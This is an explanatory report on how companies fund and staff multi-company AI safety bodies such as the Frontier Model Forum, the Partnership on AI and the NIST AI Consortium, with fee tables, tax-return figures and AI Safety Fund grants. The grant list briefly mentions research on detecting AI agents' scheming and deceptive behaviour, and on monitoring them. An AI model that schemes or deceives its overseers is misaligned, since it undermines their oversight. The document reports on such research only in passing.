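# Corporate Funding and Research Commitments in Multi-Company AI Safety Consortia

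## What is an AI safety consortium, and what can a company give it?

A consortium is a standing group of organisations, often competitors, that work on a shared task under agreed terms. An AI safety consortium studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its members may write tests for dangerous abilities, agree on good practice, warn one another of problems or pay for research. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. All four compete to build "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day.

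Companies that found an AI safety consortium usually pledge money and help with research. A pledge is a public statement that a company will give such support, whether or not a contract backs it. A pledge may lead to a safety test that nobody would have built otherwise, or only to a press release, and the wording at launch can be almost identical in either case.

A founding member is a company that sets up the body and usually helps write its charter and fill its first board. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) kept the term "founding members" for its original four companies after Amazon and Meta joined. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, has been looser about who counts as a founder. Apple was not among the five companies that announced it in September 2016, but the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists Apple among the companies whose researchers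 led its creation. Founder status can bring influence. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that each of the five companies was to have a representative on the Partnership's ten-member board.

### Why competitors pool safety work

Some of the risks fall on the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyberattacks. If one company's model helped someone carry out such an attack, its rivals would very likely face the same public anger and new laws, so a company that discovers a danger has some reason to warn the others. In their joint launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the FMF's founders promised secure channels for sharing information about risks. They said they would follow responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where a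 researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the maker before telling the public.

It is also expensive for each company to develop its own tests. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, a company needs biologists, a set of hard questions and a way to score the answers, and every rival needs the same. If each firm builds its own test, nobody can compare the scores. The FMF's founders said they would start with a public library of evaluations and benchmarks. The Appia Foundation, a newer body that writes criteria for assessing AI systems, addresses duplicated assessment further along the supply chain. The Linux Foundation (2026) explained that when a model's maker shows that it meets the relevant criteria, businesses that build on the model can reuse that evidence instead of assessing the whole system from scratch.

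A published test is as useful to companies that paid nothing for it as to those that funded it. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from what others pay for while paying little or nothing themselves. Membership fees partly address this by spreading the cost among the companies that join.

A consortium can also make safety tests more credible. Regulators have good reason to doubt a test that a company wrote for its own product, but less reason to doubt one that several rivals accept. The FMF's founders offered from the start to feed their work into government efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Parloff judged that the Partnership on AI aimed at least partly to defuse public fears. Suleyman (2016), who helped set it up, gave a different reason in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, arguing that AI's benefits depend on public engagement,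 transparency and ethical discussion as well as on good algorithms and data.

Both accounts can be true, but the balance between them affects what a company gives after the launch. A company that mainly wants to reassure people has achieved much of that at the launch, so it has less reason to keep contributing than a company that wants a usable test, which still has to be developed.

### Five legal forms

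A consortium's legal form affects who governs it and what kinds of contributions it can easily accept. AI companies have joined or funded five kinds of organizations.

- A business association serves an industry, and in the United States it usually falls in the tax category 501(c)(6). The Frontier Model Forum is one. Representatives of its member firms make up its operating board, and fees from those firms pay for it.
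- A charity, in category 501(c)(3), has to serve the public. The Partnership on AI took this form, and its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from non-profit organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page.
- In a government-run consortium, a public agency sets the programme and outside organisations sign up to help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NIST AI Consortium. Members normally sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside parties work together.
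- A project hosted by an open-source foundation uses the foundation's legal structure and support staff, which spares the companies the work of building their own. The Appia Foundation sits inside the Linux Foundation in this way, with 13 initial members that include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- A pooled grant fund collects money from several givers, and an administrator awards it to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) drew on the FMF's four founders and several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it until 2025, when Meridian announced that it was closing and the FMF took over.

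The bodies overlap. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) manages the AI Safety Fund and was also a founding member of the NIST consortium. Anthropic appears on the first membership list that NIST (2024) published, so it belonged to that consortium both directly and through the FMF. If an Anthropic engineer spends a week on a biology test, that week could plausibly count as a contribution to either body, and a total across the two might count it twice.

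### Money, and everything else

Companies give money mainly through membership fees and grants to outside researchers. Members pay regular fees as a condition of belonging, and these typically cover the consortium's own running costs, such as salaries, meetings and legal costs. Grants pay people at universities or independent institutes, who may have no other tie to the consortium. A consortium can collect substantial fees without funding any outside research.

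A company can also restrict its funding to a specific purpose or let the recipient spend it freely (unrestricted funding). The Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as unrestricted, or "non-earmarked", so that companies gain no undue influence over its agenda or particular programmes. A company that pays into a grant fund for safety research restricts its money to that purpose, though it may let others choose the projects.

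An in-kind contribution is something other than money, such as staff time, computing power, data or access to models. The NIST consortium relies heavily on these. In its call for members, NIST asks for technical expertise, models, data, products, infrastructure to support projects, and space for workshops.

In-kind help is harder to value than cash because each kind varies so widely. Staff time could mean an engineer who spends half the week building a test, or a policy manager who joins a call every quarter. Computing power lets outside researchers run experiments they could not otherwise afford, but its value depends on whether one counts what a customer would pay or what spare chips cost the company. Access to a model might mean free use of the service that any customer can buy, or a version with the safety filters switched off, from which a tester can learn far more. Data could be records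 of attempted misuse, which outsiders cannot otherwise see. Research results, such as a paper, a method or a working test, may be work the company had already done for its own reasons.

Take an invented company, Larkfield AI, whose chief executive announces at a launch event: "We commit resources to making AI safe." A year later, Larkfield might have done any one of the following:

- paid the consortium a membership fee of $500,000;
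- given $500,000 in grants to three university groups;
- lent the consortium two engineers for one day a week;
- handed out computing credits with a list price of $500,000;
- opened its newest model to ten outside testers;
- shared 20,000 prompts that users had written to get round its model's safeguards;
- published a paper that its own staff had finished before the launch.

Each of these would satisfy the promise as worded, but they vary widely in their cost to Larkfield and their benefit to others. The chief executive named no amount, date or recipient to check them against.

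The wording of real commitments can be almost as loose. In the 2016 press release for the Partnership on AI, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies wrote that founding members "will each contribute financial and research resources". Journalists interpreted this in different ways. *Tech Giants Double Down on AI Ethics* (2016), from ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, described the contributions as "staff and finances", while Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* referred to an undisclosed sum over multiple years. Both readings are reasonable, but "research resources" could also cover computing power, data or access to models.

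### From announcement to finished research

A promise goes through five steps before it yields any research. They look slightly different for money and for help in kind.

| Step | Money | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The company says in public that it will pay | The company says in public that it will lend staff, models, data or computing power |
| Signed agreement | A contract fixes the amount, the dates and any purpose | A contract names the people, equipment or data |
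| Payment | The money reaches the body | The staff start work, or the access opens |
| Spending by the body | The body pays its costs or awards grants | The body uses the help in a project |
| Finished research | Researchers complete a result that others can use | Researchers complete a result that others can use |

The order can vary, since some companies sign before they announce anything. The FMF's founders announced their support first, writing in July 2023 that they would establish a charter, governance and funding over the coming months.

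NIST tells applicants that it cannot guarantee to use the products they propose, so a member could deliver every in-kind contribution in its agreement and still see it go unused. NIST is unusually exact about staff time, though. Its *AI Consortium FAQs* page states that a member's agreement must name every person who takes part, including those who help only informally or briefly.

The AI Safety Fund shows roughly how long the later steps take. The four companies announced it on 25 October 2023, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). A day later, its administrator described an "initial funding commitment" and expected to call for proposals within a few months, in Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates the start of the first round of grants to April 2024 and the announcement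 of a further group of grantees to December 2025. The fund chose that group from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. So more than two years after the launch, some of the money had only just reached the fourth step, and the researchers receiving it had yet to produce their results.

A list of grantees is good evidence that a fund has awarded money, but it is not evidence that the grantees have finished any research.

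### The main bodies in order of date

- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta join later.
- October 2023: the FMF's founders and several philanthropists launch the AI Safety Fund.
- November 2023: NIST announces the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In May 2026 it drops "Safety" from the name, calls the body the NIST AI Consortium and widens its work to include investment in AI and its adoption.
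- July 2025: the UK government's AI Security Institute launches the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.
- December 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic and Block, a payments company, co-found the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation. It looks after shared software for AI agents and is a useful comparison for hosted projects, although safety is not its main purpose.
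- June 2026: the Linux Foundation launches the Appia Foundation.
- September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight and on the model of the body that polices US brokerage firms, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

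## What do the membership terms require?

Most of these bodies require companies to pay, but hardly any require a set amount of research help. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and the Partnership on AI do not publish what each member owes. Several open-source and standards foundations publish exact membership fees and keep technical work voluntary. The US government's consortium asks for named staff and specific expertise, but apparently very little money.

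### A duty to pay, but no published price

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) expects applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models, have a record on safety and intend to contribute. To meet the last requirement, firms had to commit to "participating in FMF workshops and activities" and to "financially supporting the FMF's safety ...", according to the FMF's *Membership* page in June 2025.

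The FMF does not state how much members must pay, and it gives no formula linking a firm's share to its size or revenue. It also sets no minimum number of staff or hours for the workshops, and no penalty for a firm that stops paying after a year. Members presumably sign agreements that fix their fees, but an outsider cannot work out from the criteria what any member owes. The tax returns partly show what members have actually paid.

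The phrase "safety efforts" is also broad. It could mean the FMF's running costs, its research or the AI Safety Fund. A firm that pays only a basic fee and a firm that also gives millions in grants could both claim to meet the criterion.

As part of the safety record criterion, firms must "provide evidence that they support AI safety research", including evaluations by third parties and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society. This requirement applies at admission and sets no continuing quota. A company could meet it by funding a university group that has no connection with the FMF. Members' only published duty to help with the FMF's own work is to take part in its workshops and activities. Sending a policy manager to a workshop would seem to satisfy that duty as well as having an engineer build a biology test.

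The other safety criteria are easier to check. A firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may lead it to delay or suspend a release. The FMF sets no minimum standard for the guidelines or the reviews, so a firm with weak ones might still qualify.

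The three-year minimum is firmer than the terms at launch. In July 2023 the founders asked only that members be willing to join shared projects and support the new body's development, and they named no period. If the founders accepted the same minimum from the start, it ran out in July 2026, but the criteria are written for applicants and the founders may have agreed to different terms.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has also widened the group of companies that could join and pay. Its 2023 announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. By September 2026, the FMF's definition covered any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer several months behind the leaders can meet it. The FMF says it chose the broader definition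 to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

Apple and the five companies that announced the Partnership on AI originally supported it through multi-year grants. According to the Partnership, each company that joins now makes an annual charitable contribution once the board has approved its application. The Partnership does not state the amount or mention any such payment from non-profit partners.

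These payments are legally gifts, for which the companies receive no goods or services, but because every company partner makes one every year, they work much like membership fees. The terms do not require partners to help with research, so a company can apparently remain a partner without doing any. Partners do provide some help. For example, the Partnership on AI based one of its 2025 publications on case studies from 18 organisations that support its guidelines for AI-generated media.

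The Partnership is more open about its total income. In 2025, companies provided 53% of its revenue and philanthropic funders provided 47%. Its 2024 Form 990, the public return that US non-profits file each year, shows revenue of $9.02 million, of which $8.38 million came from contributions and most of the rest from property rent. The 2024 figures come from ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a summary of the charity's returns since 2017, which does not separate corporate gifts from philanthropic ones. If the 2025 split also held for the 2024 contributions, companies gave about $4.4 million that year.

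| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7.5 million | $0.8 million | $6.6 million |
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million | $13.9 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |
| 2020 | $7.3 million | $8.5 million | $12.0 million |
| 2021 | $6.0 million | $8.5 million | $9.6 million |
| 2022 | $5.8 million | $8.0 million | $8.1 million |
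| 2023 | $5.9 million | $8.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 2024 | $8.4 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million |

The Partnership recorded $17.7 million in contributions in its first two years and spent $3.8 million. The founders' multi-year grants probably explain much of the gap, because a US charity normally records an unconditional grant in full when the donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. From 2019 to 2023 the Partnership spent more than it received every year, and its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) fell by more than half.

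Yearly gifts give the Partnership less certainty than multi-year grants, since each company can reconsider every year. The Partnership has not run short of money so far. Contributions in 2024 were the highest since 2018, although the summary does not show whether the increase came from companies or philanthropists.

### Research help under a government contract

The NIST consortium has the most detailed rules on research contributions. Its members normally sign a contract called a CRADA. Under US law, the federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA, but it cannot pay its partners. The partners can contribute the same kinds of resources, as well as money.

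An organisation first submits a letter of interest, which must state the role it will play, the expertise it will bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it will use. NIST screens the applicant and then invites it to sign the CRADA. The signatory must have the authority to bind the organisation legally. If a member later wants to add someone to its team, that person must wait until NIST returns a fully signed amendment.

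The NIST call for members is unusually clear about who should take part, but not about how much they must do. It invites organisations that can contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models", so expertise alone is enough. Members need expertise in only one of 11 listed areas, which range from security vulnerabilities and testing methods to psychometrics and economic analysis. The call sets no minimum number of hours. An AI company could probably qualify by naming two economists, without giving anyone access to its models. An individual CRADA could require more, but NIST offers its template only to qualifying applicants.

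The original consortium reportedly charged members $1,000 a year. Neither the current call nor NIST's FAQ mentions a fee. If NIST still charges that amount, the fee would pay for about a day of an experienced engineer's time, so almost all of the value a company contributes would be in kind.

The consortium's purpose has changed more than its method. NIST set it up to support "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium got its own new name in May 2026, and by October the call for members included a request for help with measurement science "to promote the development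 of super intelligence".

When it announced the new name, NIST (2026) explained that existing members do not have to reapply but must sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026 and told members that much of the earlier work would continue. Its six planned areas include a restarted group on chemical and biological security, which is close to the FMF's concerns. Others cover draft standards for testing AI, templates for documenting models and data, and the use of language models in intelligence analysis.

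NIST can change the programme again as government priorities shift. A company's agreement may therefore accurately record which people it offered but be a poor guide to how much safety research they will do. An engineer whom a company named in 2024 for safety work could now spend the same hours on a template for model documentation.

Under the amended CRADA, members may publicly describe their involvement only by using a fixed paragraph, which includes a statement that NIST does not endorse any product or service. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members that say more, and it asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance before publication. Members can still share NIST's announcements.

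These rules make it harder for a company to advertise its membership as proof that its models are safe, but also harder to tell the public what it has contributed. NIST gives members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, so outsiders depend heavily on what the agency chooses to publish.

### Bodies with published prices

Open-source and standards foundations usually sell membership in tiers. The prices below are yearly, and each body can change them.

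- The Agentic AI Foundation charges $350,000 for Platinum membership and $200,000 for Gold. Silver costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on the number of employees. These are the prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, its host. Others pay $5,000 to $20,000 more, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page in April 2026. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates.
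- The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) develops methods and tools for protecting AI systems, under the standards body OASIS Open. In August 2026, CoSAI's *Join Us* page listed Premier membership at $70,000. General sponsors pay from $2,600, for firms with fewer than ten employees, to $31,500, for those with 2,000 or more. Academic bodies, non-profit trade associations and some government agencies pay $1,300.
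- MLCommons builds benchmarks for AI, including AILuminate, which measures risk and reliability. A company with at least 500 full-time employees pays $90,000 a year, plus another $90,000 once on joining, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved* page in October 2025. A company with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 a year and the same again on joining. Academics join free.
- The Appia Foundation has three tiers called Steering, General and Contributor. Neither its launch announcement nor its description of the tiers includes a price.

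Suppose that Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, has 3,000 employees and does not yet belong to the Linux Foundation. It would owe:

- $55,000 a year to the Agentic AI Foundation as a Silver member;
- $31,500 a year to CoSAI as a general sponsor;
- $180,000 to MLCommons in the first year, and $90,000 a year after that.

Larkfield would pay $266,500 in the first year and $176,500 each year after that at these prices. None of the published terms would require it to lend an engineer, open a model to testers or share any data.

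Membership fees based on headcount are easy to apply but poorly reflect a company's stake in AI safety. An AI developer with 4,000 staff would pay the Agentic AI Foundation $40,000 for Silver membership if it already belonged to the Linux Foundation. A supermarket chain with 50,000 staff would pay $75,000, even if it used AI only to answer customers' emails. The Agentic AI Foundation counts employees across the whole corporate group, so a large company cannot get a lower price by joining through a small subsidiary. MLCommons checks members' size every year.

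In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had passed 300 members and named seven new Gold members, including Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and Royal Bank of Canada. At the listed price, those seven would bring in at least $1.4 million a year. The Foundation's prices in April 2026 were the same as those it published at its launch in December 2025. MLCommons charged large companies $75,000 a year in late 2024, according to its *Join Our Community* page, and its current fee is a fifth higher.

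CoSAI says its dues support services including technical administration, intellectual property management, governance, collaboration tools, outreach and events, but it does not list research grants. The technical work depends on people sent voluntarily by companies and other organisations, and any developer can take part for free. A company that pays $70,000 can therefore appear on the membership list without sending anyone, while one that sends ten engineers but pays nothing would not appear, even though it would probably do more for AI security.

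### What a member gets for its money

Members of the Agentic AI Foundation that pay higher fees get more formal power. Each Platinum member has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, full voting rights on key decisions, and influence over the budget and the approval of new technical projects. The Foundation limits this tier to eight members and listed it as unavailable in April 2026. Gold members can nominate someone for election to a shared seat. Silver members can join working groups and nominate people for committees. Associate members have no vote.

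CoSAI describes a more equal system. It offers members a seat on the governing board with one vote for each organisation, and its list of benefits does not distinguish between Premier members and general sponsors. Members vote on CoSAI's specifications, appoint people to its technical steering committee, and decide which work to put forward as a formal standard, first at OASIS and then at international bodies such as ISO.

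At MLCommons, voting rights do not depend only on payment. Academics get a vote for free after six months as individual members. A large non-profit or government body pays the same $90,000 as a large company but joins as an observer with no vote. Companies also pay for the right to submit their products to the benchmarks and have the results published. The working group on AI risk and reliability, which develops AILuminate, is open to non-members. This makes it easier for outside researchers to help with the safety benchmark, but it also lets companies follow the work without helping to fund it.

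All Appia members can join the working groups that write its specifications. According to the Appia Foundation, general members help set the direction of all its work, while contributing members take part in the areas that matter most to them. The steering committee will decide whether Appia should develop its own assessment schemes. Anyone can use the finished specifications for free, so one of the main benefits of membership is early influence over the criteria.

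FMF member firms influence decisions through the operating board. The Partnership on AI formally gives companies nothing in exchange for their gifts, though its six founding companies initially received board seats, with Google and DeepMind holding one seat in alternate years. The Partnership bars directors from deciding the content or outcome of individual projects. Whether such rules protect a body's independence depends on more than its formal voting rights.

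### How long the commitment lasts

The FMF's three-year minimum is the longest commitment in any of these published terms. CoSAI and MLCommons set yearly dues, and the Partnership on AI now asks for yearly gifts. A longer commitment helps research because a body that hires scientists or plans a two-year study needs to know that it can still pay for them after the first year. The amount also matters, since a firm could make token payments for a decade without giving enough to fund a study.

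Some yearly memberships renew automatically. In an agreement for another of its funds, the Linux Foundation renews each membership unless the member gives written notice by 1 December, and it announces any price increase by 15 October. A company that wants to leave but misses the deadline owes another year's fee. The Linux Foundation (2022) used the same clause for the GraphQL Foundation, which looks after a language for querying data. The Agentic AI Foundation has the same host and may well use similar terms.

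The Open Secure AI Alliance, formed in July 2026, reportedly places no legally binding duties on its members, so its membership terms are among the loosest. Companies with a strong interest in shared security tools may still contribute a great deal without a contract. If that interest fades, however, the Alliance would have no promised funding or staff to call on.

For an outsider, the Alliance and the FMF differ less than they first appear to. An FMF member has made a three-year commitment, which a journalist or regulator can at least ask about. But they cannot tell whether the member has paid what it owes, because the amount is not published. Whether the FMF could enforce the commitment depends on unpublished agreements.

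### The terms side by side

"Not published" means that the body's public membership terms do not give the information. Private agreements may do so.

| Body | Legal form | Money required | Research help required | Duration | What payment buys | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Business association, 501(c)(6) | Financial support; amount not published | Evidence of support for safety research; participation in workshops and activities; no quota | At least three years | Membership; member firms' representatives form the board | Not published |
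| Partnership on AI | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Yearly gift from each company; amount not published | None stated | Yearly; founders first gave multi-year grants | Formally nothing in exchange | Not published |
| NIST AI Consortium | Government-run; members normally sign a CRADA | Reportedly $1,000 a year in the original consortium; current fee not published | Expertise, products, data or models; every participant named; no minimum hours | Not published | A part in joint research; no endorsement | "Appropriate action" for unauthorised publicity; none published for failing to contribute |
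| Coalition for Secure AI | Project under OASIS Open | $1,300 to $70,000 a year | None stated; technical work open to all | Yearly dues | Board seat and votes, one per organisation | Not published |
| MLCommons | Member-funded consortium | $18,000 or $90,000 a year for companies with at least ten employees, plus the same again on joining | None stated | Yearly dues | Votes for companies; benchmark submissions | Not published |
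| Agentic AI Foundation | Linux Foundation project | $5,000 to $370,000 a year for companies | None stated | Yearly dues; minimum term not published | Platinum: board seat; Gold: chance of a shared seat; Silver: working groups | Not published |
| Appia Foundation | Linux Foundation project | Not published | None stated; working groups open to members | Not published | General: a say in all work; Contributor: a part in chosen areas | Not published |
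| Open Secure AI Alliance | Not published | No binding duty, as reported | No binding duty, as reported | Not published | Not published | Not published |

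## What have the Frontier Model Forum's founders paid for?

The founders have funded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) itself and the AI Safety Fund (AISF). Membership fees cover the FMF's operating costs, including a small staff, working groups and publications. The AISF pays outside researchers, and the four founders share its cost with four philanthropic funders. Outsiders can find a rough total for each but cannot tell how much any one company contributed to either.

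The FMF and the AISF are easy to confuse because the FMF describes both in the same annual report. The FMF's own revenue was $3 million in the latest year it reported, a quarter of the AISF's $12 million.

| | Operating budget | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All member firms, through fees | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic funders |
| Reported size | $2 million in FY2024, $3 million in FY2025 | $12 million in total |
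| What it buys | Staff, legal advice, working groups, publications | Grants to universities, research institutes and companies |
| Who runs it | The FMF | The Meridian Institute until 2025, then the FMF |
| Main figure missing | Each member's fee | The split between companies and philanthropists |

### Fees and the operating budget

The Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

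The FMF's tax return gives more detail about the first of those years. Siviq, a website that republishes US tax filings, has the Form 990 for July 2023 to June 2024. The FMF called that period "FY 2023", but it is almost certainly the annual report's FY2024, because the dues come to exactly $2 million. FY2025 would then run from July 2024 to June 2025.

By 30 June 2024 members had paid only $1.5 million of the $2 million. The FMF counts income when members owe it, whether or not the cash has arrived, and it recorded $500,000 as still to come. An unpaid invoice at the end of the year is ordinary and does not suggest that anyone defaulted. The FMF's assets on that date were:

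- $403,356 in cash and savings;
- $500,000 in money owed to it, almost certainly dues, since it had hardly any other income;
- $98,517 in intangible assets, a category that can include software and trademarks;
- $3,281 in other assets.

The FMF had net assets of $974,676 after $30,478 in unpaid bills. That is nearly a year's spending at the first year's rate, but less than half of it was cash.

The FMF spent $1,026,420 in the year, about half of its dues.

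| Spending, July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, payroll taxes and benefits | $401,888 | 39% |
| Legal fees | $202,278 | 20% |
| Advertising | $165,105 | 16% |
| Accounting and other outside services | $94,524 | 9% |
| Travel, conferences and meetings | $77,835 | 8% |
| Premises, IT and office costs | $71,888 | 7% |
| Depreciation and subscriptions | $12,902 | 1% |
| Grants | $0 | 0% |

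These are largely the costs of setting up an organisation. The FMF hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024, so it had at most one employee for much of the year. Legal fees and advertising together made up more than a third of spending. The form does not break down the advertising, which could include job adverts as well as publicity. Company representatives on the board worked an average of one hour a week, without pay from the FMF.

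The AISF had begun awarding grants by then, but the Meridian Institute was running it and the money did not pass through the FMF's accounts. The zero for grants therefore does not mean that the founders had stopped funding research.

The Frontier Model Forum appears to have spent 55% of its FY2024 outlay on programmes, 42% on administration and 3% on development, according to the charts in its annual report. In FY2025 the shares were apparently 61%, 35% and 4%. The larger share for administration in FY2024 fits a year of hiring and legal work. "Development" seems to mean raising money from members, since the tax return describes it as collecting fees and setting up an application process for new firms.

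Programmes' 55% share of the FY2024 spending on the tax return comes to about $565,000. The FMF did not publish in its annual report how much it spent in total in FY2025. If it spent all its revenue that year, programmes received about $1.8 million.

The "programmes" consist more of writing guidance and hosting working groups than of laboratory research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page gives a rough idea of what the fees paid for. In FY2024 the FMF published two issue briefs, one on red teaming (deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour) and one on measuring the computing power used in training. In FY2025 it published nine briefs and three technical reports, on subjects including biological safety tests and the security of AI models. Its biology working group brought together experts from inside and outside the member firms, and three of the nine briefs drew on their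 discussions.

Output therefore grew much faster than revenue, although a count of documents is a crude measure and the FMF had no staff for the first months of FY2024. An accountancy firm prepared the first year's tax return, but the FMF reported that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed that year's financial statements.

### The average fee

The FMF had six members in FY2025, so its revenue averaged $500,000 per member. This average doesn't show what each member paid. Equal payments would produce it, but so would $600,000 each from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and $300,000 each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

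The earlier year gives some support to a flat fee. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, less than six weeks before FY2024 ended. If they paid nothing for those weeks, the four founders paid $2 million between them, again an average of $500,000. The amount still outstanding in June 2024 was also $500,000, as if one founder had yet to pay. The FMF also has a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director, so equal fees would be natural.

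Other arrangements fit the same figures. Amazon and Meta might have owed part of their first fee by June 2024, which would make the founders' average lower. Or several firms might each have owed a smaller sum.

If the fee was a flat $500,000 a year, each founder owed $1 million for the two years, or $4 million for all four. At that rate, the three-year minimum the FMF now asks of applicants would cost a company $1.5 million.

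### From "over $10 million" to $12 million

On 25 October 2023, the founders and their philanthropic partners made a larger commitment, of "over $10 million in initial funding" for the AISF, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Later lists replace Schmidt with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation he co-founded.

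In the annual report, the Frontier Model Forum describes the AISF as a $12 million initiative. The FMF's announcements do not explain why this differs from the launch figure. A funder may have added money after the launch, the fund may have earned interest, or the launch figure may have been a cautious description of about $12 million.

The last explanation seems the most likely. The Frontier Model Forum still described the fund as having "over $10 million" in December 2025, and its page about the fund gave "$10 million+" in August 2026. The list of funders has stayed the same since the launch, apart from the change in Schmidt's name. Amazon and Meta are not on it, so joining the Forum evidently did not require them to pay into the fund.

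None of these announcements gives separate amounts for the companies and the philanthropists. The launch headline named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI next to "over $10 million for a new AI Safety Fund" and did not mention the other funders, so someone who read only the headline could credit the companies with the whole amount.

How much the founders can claim to have paid depends heavily on the missing split between the companies and the other funders. If all eight funders gave the same amount, each paid $1.5 million and the companies paid half of the $12 million. If the companies gave nine-tenths, they paid $10.8 million. The announcement would also be accurate if they gave a quarter, or $3 million.

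The founders' total is therefore very uncertain. If they owed $4 million in fees for FY2024 and FY2025, as a flat fee would imply, their combined bill, including the AISF, would be between a little over $4 million and a little under $16 million.

Earlier in 2023, the founders had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum called the AISF an important part of keeping that commitment, so a tally of the companies' safety spending could count the same grants twice, once under the fund and once under the commitment.

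### Two rounds of grants

The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants, which began in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000. The fund approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It sought new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The recipients worked on biological safety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

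The fund accepted only projects that studied deployed versions of general-purpose models. This restriction makes results relevant to products people already use, but it also rules out grants to test a model before release, when a company could most easily delay the launch.

In late 2024, the fund opened its second round to proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or other media). It received more than 100 proposals by the January 2025 deadline. In November 2025, the FMF awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, so at most roughly one applicant in ten succeeded. The grants averaged about $473,000, considerably more than in the first round.

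The Frontier Model Forum named all 11 recipients and their projects but did not give the size of each grant.

| Recipient | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, meaning the hidden pursuit of unwanted goals, without access to the model's inner workings |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of biological threats that mimic proteins |
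| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | The gap between language models' safety and the strength of attacks on them |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, probably for industrial control systems, and a study of how much AI helps people |
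| SecureBio | AI agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | The use of sanctions to regulate groups of AI agents |

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights had already built tests with AISF money. A small fund has good reason to return to teams that have delivered, especially in biosecurity, where few groups have the expertise. Because of these repeat grants, the two rounds probably reached no more than 21 different organisations.

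### What is left

The two rounds add up to a little more than $9.2 million, but the executive director wrote in the annual report that the FMF had allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the AISF. The two rounds don't account for the difference of about $800,000 or more.

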